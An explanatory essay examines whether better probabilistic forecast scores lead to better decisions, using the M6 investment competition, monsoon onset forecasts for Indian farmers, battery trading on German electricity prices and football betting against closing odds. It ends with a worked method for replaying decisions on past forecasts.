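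In a test on stock index futures, recalibration reduced the decision loss by more than 30% compared with the uncalibrated forecasts. Limits constrained the position on 5.1% of occasions, down from 16.0%. In a period of falling prices, the Sharpe ratio improved from −3.62 to −2.29, so both versions lost money. Negative Sharpe ratios are hard to compare because more risk can improve them. A strategy that loses 2% has a ratio of −2 if its standard deviation is 1%, but −1 if its standard deviation is 2%. The reduction in decision loss is therefore stronger evidence, though it applies to an investor with those costs and limits. Investors with different ones can run the same comparison if they fix the decision rule before they know the results.

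## What the M6 competition found

M6 set out to address, among other questions, how performance on a strictly proper score relates to investment performance (International Institute of Forecasters, *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition*, 2022). The organisers scored the same teams on both for a year and found almost no relation. There are at least four possible reasons, with different implications for someone who chooses a forecaster by RPS.

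### The contest

M6 ran for twelve four-week rounds between March 2022 and February 2023. Half of its 100 assets were S&P 500 shares, spread across industries in about the same proportions as the index. The other half were exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which mostly hold baskets of shares, bonds or commodities. Teams could submit new probabilities and weights before each round, and if they didn't, their previous entry carried over. They had to invest at least a quarter of their capital.

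The organisers offered $300,000 in prizes for forecasting, investing and the average of a team's two ranks. Of the 226 teams, 163 entered from the first round and so qualified for the full-year table. Only 26 of those made a new submission every round, and 39 never changed their first one.

A team's IR for the year was its total return divided by the standard deviation of its daily returns, which gives a number roughly 15 times the figure an investor would expect to see. The benchmark portfolio, which held equal amounts of all 100 assets, returned 0.5% with a daily standard deviation of 1.2%, for an IR of 0.45. Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, calculate its annualised Sharpe ratio as 0.03.

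Most of the detailed results come from the preprint that Makridakis and colleagues released in 2023. They published the final version in 2025, and its abstract states the same findings without numbers. In the same journal issue, *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6* (Huang, Newton and colleagues, 2025) repeats two of the preprint's numbers, the benchmark's IR of 0.453 and the teams' mean IR of −3.421.

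### Small but real gains in forecasting

Only 38 of the 163 teams beat the uniform forecast's score of 0.16. The best team scored 0.1565, which is 2.2% better. For users spread evenly over thresholds and cost–loss ratios, this improvement lowers average regret by about 0.2% of the loss at stake.

The median score was 0.162 and the mean 0.179, so a minority of teams did far worse than the uniform forecast. Overconfidence was common even among the 38 teams that beat it. When those teams gave an outcome a probability above 30%, it happened less often than they forecast, and the gap widened as the probabilities rose. Averaging the forecasts of all 138 teams that submitted something other than the uniform forecast gave a score better than 0.16, although most of those teams scored worse than that individually. Averaging makes extreme probabilities more moderate, which probably explains much of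 the gain.

The improvements were small but hard to attribute to luck. If beating the uniform forecast in a given month were a coin toss, a team would have a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing it twelve months in a row. We would expect 0.03 such teams among 138, but there were three. Teams with similar forecasts tend to succeed together, so the three results aren't independent evidence, but some forecasters clearly had skill.

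### Almost no link with investment results

Of the 163 teams, 38 beat the uniform forecast, 47 beat the benchmark portfolio, and 11 beat both. If the two achievements had been unrelated, the expected number beating both would also have been about 11 (38 × 47/163). Teams that beat the uniform forecast were therefore no more likely than the others to beat the benchmark portfolio.

The correlation between RPS and IR across the 138 teams was 0.04. Lower RPS and higher IR are better, so the correlation would be negative if better forecasters tended to be better investors. The estimate of 0.04 implies that they did very slightly worse, but with 138 teams the 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.21, which is compatible with no link or a weak one in either direction.

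Makridakis and colleagues report a much higher correlation, 0.7, among the top 20% of teams by overall rank. They interpret it as a sign that these teams tended to do well at both tasks. But they describe the figure as the correlation between IR and RPS. Because a lower RPS is better, a positive correlation means that the better investors in this group tended to be worse forecasters.

Selecting teams by overall rank would produce such a pattern even if the two skills were unrelated, because overall rank is the average of the two ranks. Among the 138 teams, one that came 7th in forecasting could reach the top fifth with a mediocre portfolio, but one that came 80th would have to come about 7th or better in investing. If the two ranks are independent among all teams, their correlation within the top fifth is −0.5, which corresponds to roughly +0.5 between RPS and IR. The top fifth has only about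 28 teams, so the correlation between RPS and IR could reach 0.7 by chance.

Selection doesn't fully explain why the correlation disappears once the group includes more than 40% of the teams, though a few extreme scores could have that effect. If the organisers reversed the sign of the RPS before calculating the correlation, which the preprint doesn't mention, then 0.7 would be evidence of a link, because selection pushes the correlation in the other direction. The correlation for all 138 teams is the safer figure. The correlation for the top 5% was 0.12, but that group has only about seven teams.

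### Forecasts of volatility

At least three of the best eight forecasters did well mainly by predicting how far assets would move, not which way. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) describes the entry that won the overall prize after coming 4th in forecasting and 6th in investing. Staněk says its good RPS, 0.1569, was "entirely driven by predicting volatility". When the model gave an asset a high chance of finishing in the top fifth, it usually also gave it a high chance of finishing in the bottom fifth. Before the contest, Staněk tried several ways of turning the probabilities into a portfolio, but none passed tests on past data.

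The remaining small asymmetries in the probabilities didn't help either. Staněk suspects they came from the shape of the return distributions. An asset that usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot will often finish in the upper fifths, but its expected return may be no higher than that of other assets.

de Vilmarest and Werge (2023), in *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting*, describe the entry of team AdaGaussMC, which came 5th in forecasting and 42nd in investing. They assumed that all assets of the same class had the same expected return, and concentrated on forecasting each asset's volatility. Their portfolio finished only a little ahead of the benchmark, which would have come 48th.

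They also published how often each class of asset landed in each fifth between 2015 and 2020. The table lists their figures in M6's order, from worst to best, and leaves out three commodity funds. The last two columns show how much a forecast of these frequencies would improve on the uniform forecast's 0.16 if those frequencies were the true probabilities. These columns separate spread from direction by averaging each forecast with its mirror image, as in the previous section.

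| Class | Worst fifth | 2 | 3 | 4 | Best fifth | Expected quintile | Gain from spread | Gain from direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks (50) | 23.7% | 15.1% | 14.4% | 18.1% | 28.7% | 3.13 | 0.0019 | 0.0009 |
| Equity ETFs (37) | 13.1% | 23.9% | 27.8% | 24.2% | 10.9% | 2.96 | 0.0032 | 0.0001 |
| Bond ETFs (9) | 17.6% | 34.6% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 9.5% | 2.64 | 0.0018 | 0.0083 |
| Volatility ETF (1) | 62.5% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.7% | 28.7% | 2.33 | 0.0296 | 0.0226 |

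Individual stocks are more volatile than funds that hold many of them, so they finish at the extremes more often. Over all 100 assets, a little more than three-fifths of the gain comes from spread. The rest is directional and is largely a single bet that stocks will beat bonds and the volatility fund, as they did in those six years. That bet would have left an investor with little diversification, and the S&P 500 lost about 4% over the M6 year.

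A simple forecast can achieve most of the available improvement over the uniform forecast. De Vilmarest and Werge tested a fixed forecast that gave each asset its own 2015–2020 frequencies. It scored 0.1570 over the last nine months of 2021. They point out that its gap to the uniform forecast is larger than its gap to the best M6 teams.

Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, used a similar idea in M6 itself. The forecast averaged the recent frequencies for an asset's type (stock or ETF) with the asset's own history. It scored 0.1573 and came 8th. Vilar calls the gains over the uniform forecast "largely non-actionable" because they come from nearly symmetric distributions. Vilar's portfolio, which came 36th, followed a separate rule. Vilar bought stocks that had done well over 120 trading days but not too well over the last 40, and later also shorted ETFs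 to reduce volatility.

Volatility explains why a good RPS helped the top teams so little. Overconfidence is a more likely explanation for the rest of the table, where scores were often much worse than 0.16. As the previous section showed, exaggerating a weak directional signal worsens the RPS but not the portfolio, so differences in RPS between overconfident teams may mainly reflect how much they exaggerated.

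### Forecasts that teams didn't use

Many teams seem to have treated forecasting and investing as separate tasks, which the prizes allowed. To measure this, Makridakis and colleagues multiplied each asset's weight by its five probabilities and averaged the results over a team's assets and rounds. The five averages show how much the team invested, on balance, in each predicted fifth. The researchers correlated these averages with the fifths' ranks, 1 to 5. A team that bought its predicted winners and shorted its predicted losers would have a correlation close to 1.

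Only 59 teams scored 0.5 or more. Another 42 scored between −0.25 and 0.25, and 16 scored −0.25 or below, meaning they tended to bet against their own forecasts. Strongly connected teams had better portfolios on average than unconnected teams, but weakly connected teams did about as well, and the ranges overlapped heavily. Some of the most strongly connected teams also had the worst RPS, as one would expect of teams that made bold directional forecasts and invested in them.

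At a conference in 2023, some attendees suggested that many teams had not bothered to forecast. Makridakis and colleagues disagree, because every portfolio implies some forecast. They calculated which return forecasts would have made each submitted portfolio the best possible, and compared these with the forecasts the team had submitted. The average correlation was 0.32, so the portfolios did reflect the forecasts to some extent.

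If poor use of the forecasts was the main problem, building portfolios more effectively from the same forecasts should have improved results. The organisers tested this with the procedure described in the previous section. They sorted all submissions into five groups by realised IC, the IC the forecasts turned out to have. They built one set of portfolios with no minimum level of risk and another that aimed for at least as much risk as the team had taken. The table gives the median IR in each group, apparently on the usual annual scale rather than the leaderboard's. The bottom row is the simple average of the five medians.

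| Realised IC | Submitted portfolio | Re-optimised | Re-optimised with a minimum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −1.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| −0.08 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.2 |
| 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0.08 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.22 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Average of the five | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Averaged over the groups, re-optimising made hardly any difference. It helped the submissions whose forecasts had been right and hurt those whose forecasts had been wrong. Makridakis and colleagues emphasise the gains in the top two groups, but nobody could have known in advance which group a submission would be in. The realised IC depends on the same four weeks of returns as the IR, so a portfolio that follows its forecasts closely is almost bound to do well in a group selected because the forecasts came true.

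Selecting teams by RPS is a fairer test, although this too uses the whole year's results. For the ten best forecasters, re-optimising raised the mean IR from 0.23 to 0.87, but the median only from 0.37 to 0.50. A small number of submissions therefore account for most of the improvement in the mean. Luck could also account for much of it. An annualised IR measured over four weeks has a standard error of about 3.5. Even if the ten teams' 120 results were all independent, their average would have a standard error of about 0.3, and they are far from independent because the teams faced the same markets. The gain of 0.64 in the mean is not convincing evidence unless the old and new portfolios' returns were closely correlated.

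The ten best investors, by contrast, would have had lower IRs on average with portfolios built from their forecasts. Their mean IR would have fallen from 2.05 to 0.65, and their median from 1.15 to −0.12. Part of this fall was to be expected, since the organisers had selected these teams for their unusually high IRs. But the fall also means that the submitted forecasts don't explain the winning returns.

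Makridakis and colleagues conclude that teams took much more risk than their forecasts justified. The typical submitted portfolio had a predicted volatility of about 11% a year, compared with less than 1% for the version re-optimised without a minimum risk. But the teams were hurt by their mix of positions. The amount of risk can't explain a low IR, because doubling every weight doubles both the return and its standard deviation, so the ratio hardly changes. Staněk estimates that investing the minimum of 0.25 instead of the full 1 added only about 0.07 to the benchmark portfolio's IR in each round.

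### One year of returns

On M6's scale, the standard error of an IR is about the square root of the number of trading days, or about 15 for M6's 238 days. A team with no skill could easily finish with an IR of 15 or −15. The actual IRs ranged from −29 to 33, with a standard deviation of about 10 across teams whose portfolios differed from the benchmark.

In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio. The standard test was useless because it found a difference in every simulation of 163 equally skilled teams. Staněk therefore obtained new critical values by randomly reversing the signs of the teams' portfolios, which removes any skill but keeps the structure of the data. With this correction, the p-value was 0.926, so the results give no reason to think any team was better than another.

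A high p-value doesn't prove that the teams were equal, since one year of data is too little to detect any but very large differences. In Staněk's simulations, a team whose expected IR is nearly twice that of an equal-weighted portfolio finishes in the top ten only 15% of the time. Teams that pick their positions at random produce results as extreme as the real ones. The top 1% of random portfolios had an IR of about 30 or more, compared with 26 for the top 1% in M6.

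Schneider and colleagues get a different answer from a related test. They measured each team's alpha, meaning its return after allowing for its exposure to the S&P 500, and strongly rejected the hypothesis that all 163 alphas were zero. But only five alphas were individually significant at the 5% level, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance, and four of those five were negative. A joint test of so many teams over 238 days is vulnerable to the kind of false alarm that Staněk had to correct, and 15 teams had returns identical to the benchmark's, which makes the calculation unstable. The result is weak evidence of skill and no evidence that several teams had a positive alpha.

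They also looked at whether success lasted. An investor who put money each month into the ten teams with the best returns in the previous month would have turned $100 into $87.46. Choosing the ten worst would have produced $106.95. This gives no support to the idea that the previous month's winners were skilled, though eleven monthly decisions are too few to justify backing the losers.

The monthly investment results contrast with the forecasting results. No team beat the benchmark portfolio in all twelve months, and only four beat it in nine or more. If each month had been a coin toss, about eleven of the 148 teams whose portfolios differed from the benchmark would have beaten it in nine or more. *Unraveling the effect of engagement and consistency* (Kaltsounis, Theodorou and colleagues, 2025) finds that consistent monthly performance mattered more for profitable investing than frequent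 updating, but also identifies many cases in which luck helped.

Noise this large would hide a real link between RPS and IR. Suppose skill accounted for a tenth of the variance in IR between teams and luck for the rest. Even if the RPS measured that skill perfectly, its correlation with IR would be only about −0.3. If the correlation between RPS and skill were −1/3 instead of −1, the correlation between RPS and IR would be about −0.1, which is inside the interval for the observed 0.04.

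### Playing for rank

M6 gave prizes to teams that finished near the top, and the best portfolio for that goal differs from the one with the highest expected IR. About three-quarters of the teams' positions were long, so most teams rose and fell with the market. A team with a similar portfolio had little chance of overtaking the others. Shorting more assets made a team's results differ from theirs, which raised its chances of finishing first and of finishing last.

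Staněk did this openly. He had no directional forecast, so he gave every asset the same small weight and changed only whether he held it long or short. He held all 100 assets long for the first four rounds, shorted ten of them in the next three, and shorted all 100 in the eighth, after his overall ranking had worsened. The benchmark portfolio happened to lose about 7% in that round, which moved him up the rankings. He then went back to holding everything long, so that his returns would move with those of the teams behind him. He attributes his final place mostly to chance.

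In Staněk's simulations, a team that plays for first place in this way wins 1.9% of the time, and a team that picks positions at random wins 0.6% of the time. The first team's expected IR is −6.8, and the random team's is 3.0. When he repeated the simulations with resampled M6 returns and portfolios, the first team's chance of winning rose to 5.9%. Choosing a fund manager by contest rank could therefore mean choosing a strategy with a negative expected return.

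The real entries fit this account. Teams with more short positions than the median took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarterly tables and the full-year one. They were also over-represented at the bottom. When Schneider and colleagues built random portfolios of ten assets, the entirely long ones never matched the winners' Sharpe ratios, but those that mixed long and short positions had a wider range of ratios than the M6 teams did. These results don't show how many teams were deliberately playing for rank, because mixing long and short positions is also an ordinary way to reduce market risk.

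### Methods that skip the forecast, and longer tests

The RPS matters less to an investor who never produces quintile probabilities. Huang and colleagues choose portfolio weights directly from past data instead of first estimating returns and then optimising. On the M6 data, their method returned 9.5% with an IR of 5.045, and they contrast this IR with the teams' mean of −3.421. But at least 16 teams did better in the live contest, and Huang and colleagues ran their method afterwards, when the returns were already known. An IR of 5 is also just a third of a standard error above zero.

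The winner of the investment contest did use forecasts. *Adaptive forecasting in dynamic markets* (Catlin, 2025) describes AutoTS, a program that searches through many forecasting models, keeps adjusting the ones that perform best on measures the user chooses, and converts the results into positions. Catlin reports that no single model was best. We can't tell from one winning year whether the search or the conversion was responsible, or whether either would work again.

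M6 shows that a forecaster can beat the uniform forecast month after month without gaining any visible advantage as an investor. It doesn't show that a better RPS is worthless to investors, because few of the leading forecasts seem to have contained much information about direction, and the investment results were too noisy to reveal a modest benefit. The competition also covered only one set of 100 assets over one year. The International Institute of Forecasters had warned beforehand that one year would limit how well the awards could reflect rare, extreme returns.

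Makridakis and colleagues would have liked a contest of two to five years, but even that would be short. It takes about 31 years of returns to have an 80% chance of showing that an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 is above zero. Their other suggestion, that teams submit their programs instead of their forecasts, is more promising. Organisers could then run each program over many more periods, though they would have to make sure that none had learned from the test data. They could also apply the same portfolio rule to every team's forecasts, so that any difference in returns would come from the forecasts.

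## Evidence from farming, electricity trading and betting

Three studies from 2026 concern users quite unlike M6's investors: Indian farmers waiting for the monsoon, the owner of a battery, and people who bet on Italian football. Only the battery study calculated what acting on the forecasts would have earned, while the other two measured scores alone.

### Monsoon forecasts for Indian farmers

Farmers who sow at the first rain may lose the crop if a dry spell follows, but waiting too long costs them part of the growing season. *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that forecasts when lasting rain will begin locally. In 2025 a government programme sent the system's forecasts each week to 38 million farmers in 13 states.

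Each forecast covers an area about 200 km across and gives five probabilities for when the rains will start, one for each of the next four weeks and one for any later date. Suppose the rains start in week 3. One forecast gave the five periods 5%, 35%, 40%, 15% and 5%, and another gave them 35%, 5%, 40%, 5% and 15%. Both have a Brier score of 0.51, but the first has an RPS of 0.205 and the second 0.345. A farmer who sows when the chance of the rains starting within a week is above 30% would have waited with the first forecast. With the second, the farmer would have sown immediately, and the seed would have lain in dry ground for at least two weeks.

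The programme designed its forecasts around farmers' decisions. The rains count as having begun only if no ten-day dry spell follows within 30 days, because such a spell could kill young crops. Focus groups indicated that farmers don't generally regard rain in April or May as monsoon rain, so the definition also ignores dates before the monsoon reaches Kerala, in the far south. The programme sent probabilities instead of advice because families with outside income can risk a false start that would ruin families without it.

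Aitken and colleagues also chose their reference forecast with farmers in mind. The usual reference is the historical distribution of onset dates, which doesn't account for a farmer being able to see whether the rains have started. In one area, if they haven't started by 26 June, the historical distribution gives only a 9% chance that they will start in the following week. Ruling out the dates that have already passed raises that to 42%. Aitken and colleagues argue that nobody should send out forecasts that can't beat this updated reference. At longer lead times, the AI weather models they tested couldn't beat it on their own, so the team combined two of the models with the updated historical probabilities.

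The table compares the combined model with the fixed historical distribution. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen week in which the rains began than to a randomly chosen week in which they didn't. Higher is better, and AUC doesn't measure calibration.

| | Historical distribution, 2000–2024 | Combined model's improvement, 2000–2024 | Improvement, 2025 |
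|---|---|---|---|
| RPS (plain sum) | 0.611 | 20–25% | About 20% |
| Brier score | 0.583 | 5–10% | About 20% |
| AUC | 0.810 | 3–5 points | 20 points |

For users spread evenly over thresholds and cost–loss ratios, the RPS improvement in 2000–2024 would save between 1.5% and 1.9% of the loss at stake per decision. This overstates the gain because it assumes that farmers without the forecast would ignore the fact that the rains haven't come. The same assumption probably also explains why the RPS improved so much more than the Brier score. Late in the season, the historical distribution gives too low a cumulative probability at every threshold, and the RPS counts the error at each one. Against the updated reference, the combined model improved the Brier score by about 15% one week ahead, and by less at longer lead times.

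The combined model's large advantage in 2025 came mainly from a weak reference, the historical distribution. The monsoon arrived early and then stalled for more than two weeks, which made the historical distribution a poor guide, while the combined model was about as accurate as in a typical year. In seven areas, the rains had begun before the first forecast went out, so the forecasts there came too late to be useful for sowing, whatever their score.

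Aitken and colleagues did not measure whether the 2025 forecasts changed what farmers did or earned. They cite earlier randomised experiments in which forecasts did change farmers' decisions, and argue that decisions are the right thing to measure. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a flood, farmers pay for precautions, and no flood comes. A comparison of that season's profits would make the forecast look harmful, however many farmers took part, because they all had the same weather. A changed decision shows that the farmer expected to gain from it, which is evidence of a benefit only if the forecasts are well calibrated, include what farmers already know, and are understood correctly. An overconfident forecast, for example, can change many decisions for the worse.

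### Running a battery on price forecasts

A battery owner's profit is easier to calculate. In Germany's day-ahead auction, traders buy and sell electricity for each hour of the following day, and the owner tries to charge when power is cheap and sell when it is expensive. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2026) simulates a battery that stores 10 MWh and loses 5% of the energy when charging and another 5% when discharging. The owner buys about 10.5 MWh to fill it and can sell 9.5 MWh. Buying at €50 per MWh and selling at €100 makes €424. Buying at €90 and selling at €99 loses €7, so even a correct forecast of the cheapest and most expensive hours doesn't guarantee a profitable trade.

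They fitted seven forecasting models to prices from 2015 to 2018 and tested them on the next five years. Most of their scores, including the CRPS, are for continuous prices, so they are relevant to the RPS only by analogy. But they also used the RPS to score forecasts of each hour's place in the day's price ranking, from 1 to 24. The RPS was 2.91 for forecasts made by drawing past days at random, between 1.72 and 1.75 for two simple regressions, and 1.47 for the best model. The printed formula divides by the number of ranks, but a score divided that way can't exceed 1, so these figures must be undivided sums.

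When the owner maximised expected profit, the models with the best scores also brought in the most money. This is a limited test, because such an owner needs only the expected prices, not the rest of the distribution.

The rankings differed when the owner wanted to limit risk. Hirsch and Ziel had this owner maximise the average result over the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of the model's predicted outcomes. The table shows six of the models. The last column gives the share of days on which a four-hour battery, charged and discharged once a day, did worse than the model's predicted worst-10% level. This share should be 10%.

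| Model | CRPS (€ per MWh) | Days below the worst-10% level |
|---|---|---|
| Past days drawn at random | 56.3 | 7% |
| Last week's prices plus past errors | 29.2 | 41% |
| Simple regression, resampled errors | 13.5 | 32% |
| Simple regression, normal errors | 13.2 | 22% |
| Flexible regression, hours independent | 10.8 | 25% |
| Flexible regression, hours correlated | 10.8 | 17% |

The simple regression with resampled errors made the most money under the two more cautious settings, although its CRPS was about 26% worse than the best. It also understated the risk badly. The owner had asked for caution and, without knowing it, was taking much larger risks than the model predicted. The higher profit is therefore no reason to prefer this model. (The caption to the study's figures reverses their sign, but a rate 31 points below 10% would be negative, so only the reading used here is possible.)

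The last two models have the same CRPS because, for each hour, they both forecast the same price distribution. Like the RPS of a set of assets, the CRPS doesn't measure how prices move together. The two models' scores for price rankings differ because an hour's rank depends on the prices in all the other hours.

Profit can also fail to distinguish a good forecast from a poor one. Suppose the expected prices in six successive hours are €20, €30, €80, €70, €110 and €120, and a poor forecast gives €20, €90, €30, €100, €60 and €120. Ignoring losses, a battery that charges 1 MWh in one hour earns €100 with either forecast, because both identify the same cheapest and most expensive hours. A battery that needs two hours to charge 2 MWh earns €180 with the correct forecast but only €90 with the poor one. A model chosen by its profits with the first battery could therefore be a bad choice for the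 second.

Some trading rules also make a dishonest forecast more profitable. In one rule, the owner takes a buying limit and a selling limit from the forecast distribution and trades only if the market meets both. Suppose the two prices are independent and normal, with means of €50 and €100 and standard deviations of €10. The owner sets each limit so that the forecast gives it a 75% chance of being met. With an honest forecast, the expected profit is about €33 per MWh before losses. If the forecaster doubles the stated standard deviations, the limits become looser, the owner trades more often, and the expected profit rises to about €44. Hirsch and Ziel show that this rule isn't a proper score, though researchers have often used it to compare forecasts.

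### Football forecasts against the closing price

A bettor has to do better than the odds, which are themselves a forecast. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (Pitcan, 2026) compares a standard football model with the closing odds, the last odds before kick-off, in Italy's Serie A. The model rates each club's attack and defence from past goals, giving recent matches more weight. The test covered 2,660 matches over seven seasons, and no forecast used results from after its date. The RPS here is the sum divided by two, the number of thresholds.

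| Forecast | RPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, margin removed | 0.1905 | 0.962 |
| Model based on goals | 0.1972 | 0.986 |
| Model based on shots on target | 0.2001 | 0.996 |
| Past frequencies of the three results | 0.2318 | 1.085 |
| Equal thirds | 0.2340 | 1.099 |

Compared with past frequencies, the goals model has a skill score of 15% and the odds have a skill score of 18%. Their RPS differs by 0.0067, with a 95% interval from 0.0046 to 0.0088 from a paired bootstrap, and the odds did better in all seven seasons.

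A forecast with a worse score can still contain information the odds lack, so Pitcan also tested whether mixing the model's forecast with the odds helped. The mixture raises the market's probability for each result to the power 1 − w and the model's to the power w, multiplies them, and rescales the three products to add up to 1. The best weight w for the model, chosen on earlier seasons, was zero. The best weight for the shots model was 0.35 when it was mixed with the goals model, so it did add information, but zero when it was mixed with the odds. The people setting and betting at those odds had apparently already accounted for the information in both models.

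Closing odds were a demanding benchmark because they can reflect injuries and line-ups missing from the models' data. Someone who bets several days earlier faces different odds. Pitcan tracked no betting returns, so the study shows only that the model added nothing to the closing forecast. Language models did not clearly beat closing odds either in *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026). The odds had an RPS of 0.150 over 104 matches, and no model's advantage over them on the Brier score remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

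The bookmaker's margin makes the bettor's task even harder. Suppose the true chances are 50% for a home win, 27% for a draw and 23% for an away win, and the bookmaker offers decimal odds of 1.90, 3.52 and 4.13. A winning £1 bet on the home side returns £1.90, including the stake. The inverses of the three odds add up to 105%, and the 5% above 100% is the margin. A bettor whose model gives the home side a 55% chance expects to gain 0.55 × 1.90 − 1 = 4.5%. If the odds already reflect all the useful information in the model, the home side's true chance is still 50%, and the bettor loses 5% on average.

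A better forecast than the bookmaker's may still earn nothing. If the true chances are 52%, 26% and 22%, a bettor who knows them exactly has a better expected RPS than the bookmaker, by 0.0005 as a plain sum. But the expected returns on the three bets are −1.2%, −8.5% and −9.1%, so the bettor's best choice is not to bet.

### When the worse forecast makes money

*Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) shows that a model less accurate than the market can still be profitable if its errors differ enough from the market's. For example, suppose a bookmaker offers 1.90 on both sides of every match in a sport without draws, which implies a 50% chance for each side. The home side's true chance is 60% in half the matches and 40% in the rest, and a model estimates these chances as 75% and 25%. The model's squared error against the true chance is 0.0225, more than twice the bookmaker's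 0.01. Yet equal bets on the side the model favours return 0.6 × 1.90 − 1 = 14% on average.

Whether the bettor makes money then depends on the size of the bets. A bettor who trusted the 75% and followed Kelly's rule would stake 47% of their wealth on each match, and that wealth would shrink by about 4.3% per bet in logarithmic terms. *KellyBench* (2026) also points out that a Kelly bettor's probabilities must be closer to the truth than the market's for their wealth to grow. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) finds that a less accurate model can earn a higher return if it disagrees with the market enough, and that the return also depends on the betting rule.

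A model is also most likely to be wrong where it disagrees with the market, so a bettor who backs only the outcomes that the model rates more highly than the market does will back many that it overestimates. *JockeyBench* (2026) measured this with nine language models that forecast horse races. When the models made the forecasts directly, seven of the nine underestimated how often their top picks would win. On the bets that the Kelly rule selected, all nine overestimated how often the horses would win. One model gave its selected horses an average chance of 16.8%, but only 5.2% of them won. Equal stakes on those bets would still have lost 55% of the money, so the size of the bets wasn't the main problem. Good calibration across all forecasts therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration on the ones a person acts on.

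A few studies have tracked returns directly. In *Machine learning for sports betting*, Walsh and Joshi (2024) chose models for betting on US professional basketball by either calibration or accuracy. The models chosen for calibration returned 34.69% on average, and those chosen for accuracy lost 35.17%. Accuracy is a weak comparison because it ignores the size of a probability, which a bettor needs to judge the odds. The returns also come from a single season, and a gain of 35% on money staked is too large to expect again. Calibration can't be enough by itself, since Pitcan's goals model was better calibrated than the market for home wins but added no information to the odds.

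In *Asian Handicap football betting with Rating-based Hybrid Bayesian Networks*, Constantinou (2020) reports both RPS and simulated betting returns for 13 Premier League seasons. The model's RPS averaged 0.195 and varied little, from 0.184 to 0.213. The simulated bettor placed equal stakes whenever the model's probability exceeded the one implied by the odds by some minimum gap. Small gaps were unprofitable. At average odds, a gap of eight percentage points made the most profit, but identifying it required the results of all 13 seasons. The best gap also varied so much between seasons that Constantinou doubts anyone could choose it in advance. Choosing the most profitable gap for each season in hindsight gave a return of 13% at average odds, which he regards as unrealistic.

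Scores and profits sometimes rank forecasters the same way. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) ranked forecasters of the 2024 US presidential election by Brier score and by the profit of an investor who traded on their probabilities. For the national race and the battleground states, both rankings put betting exchanges first, bookmakers second and models based on polls last. The Brier score alone would have led to the same choice of forecaster here, though one election provides few independent outcomes.

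### Replaying the decision

Someone with past forecasts and outcomes can test how much the forecasts would have improved their own decisions. They fix a rule for acting on the forecasts, apply it to a period not used to build the model or choose the rule, and compare the result, after costs, with how they would have done without the forecasts.

Suppose a farmer can delay sowing at a cost of 10, or sow at the first rain and lose 50 if it is a false start. Waiting makes sense when the chance of a false start is above 20%. In 25 held-out seasons there were eight false starts. The forecasts would have led the farmer to wait in 12 seasons and sow at the first rain in the other 13, one of which was a false start.

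| Policy | Total cost over 25 seasons | Cost per season |
|---|---|---|
| Always sow at the first rain | 400 | 16.0 |
| Always wait | 250 | 10.0 |
| Follow the forecast | 170 | 6.8 |

Without the forecast, a farmer who knows from the local record that false starts happen about a third of the time would always wait. Compared with always waiting, the forecast saves 3.2 per season, or 1.2 if it costs 2 per season to receive. It saves 9.2 compared with always sowing, but that figure overstates its value to this farmer. A bettor's alternative is usually not to bet, which costs nothing, so a strategy that loses money is worse than not betting, even if it loses less than its rivals.

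The replay must use only forecasts that the user could have had at the time. When auditors of Pitcan's program deliberately added a one-line error that let the model use later results, its RPS improved by 0.0123, enough for it to beat the market instead of clearly losing to it. Constantinou's model used data from later seasons to estimate how possession and shots lead to goals, on the argument that these relationships are stable, so its returns do not come from a strict replay.

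*Not feeling the buzz* (2023) warns that simulated betting returns are especially sensitive to unusually high odds, some of which are recording errors. A bettor can also appear skilful by taking odds far above the average, regardless of the model's forecasts. Large trades add a cost because they move the price. Hirsch and Ziel kept their battery small partly so that they could ignore this effect.

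The noise in realised losses affects replays too. Pitcan's 2,660 matches were enough to establish a small difference in RPS, but a bettor at odds of 1.90 would need more than 17,000 bets to have an 80% chance of showing that a true profit of 2% per bet is above zero. The farmer's 25 seasons are much too few, since one more missed false start would have cut the saving from 3.2 to 1.2 per season, less than the forecast costs. With so little data, the farmer should also check how well the forecasts did at the thresholds that matter for sowing, and run the replay again with somewhat different costs to see whether the answer changes.
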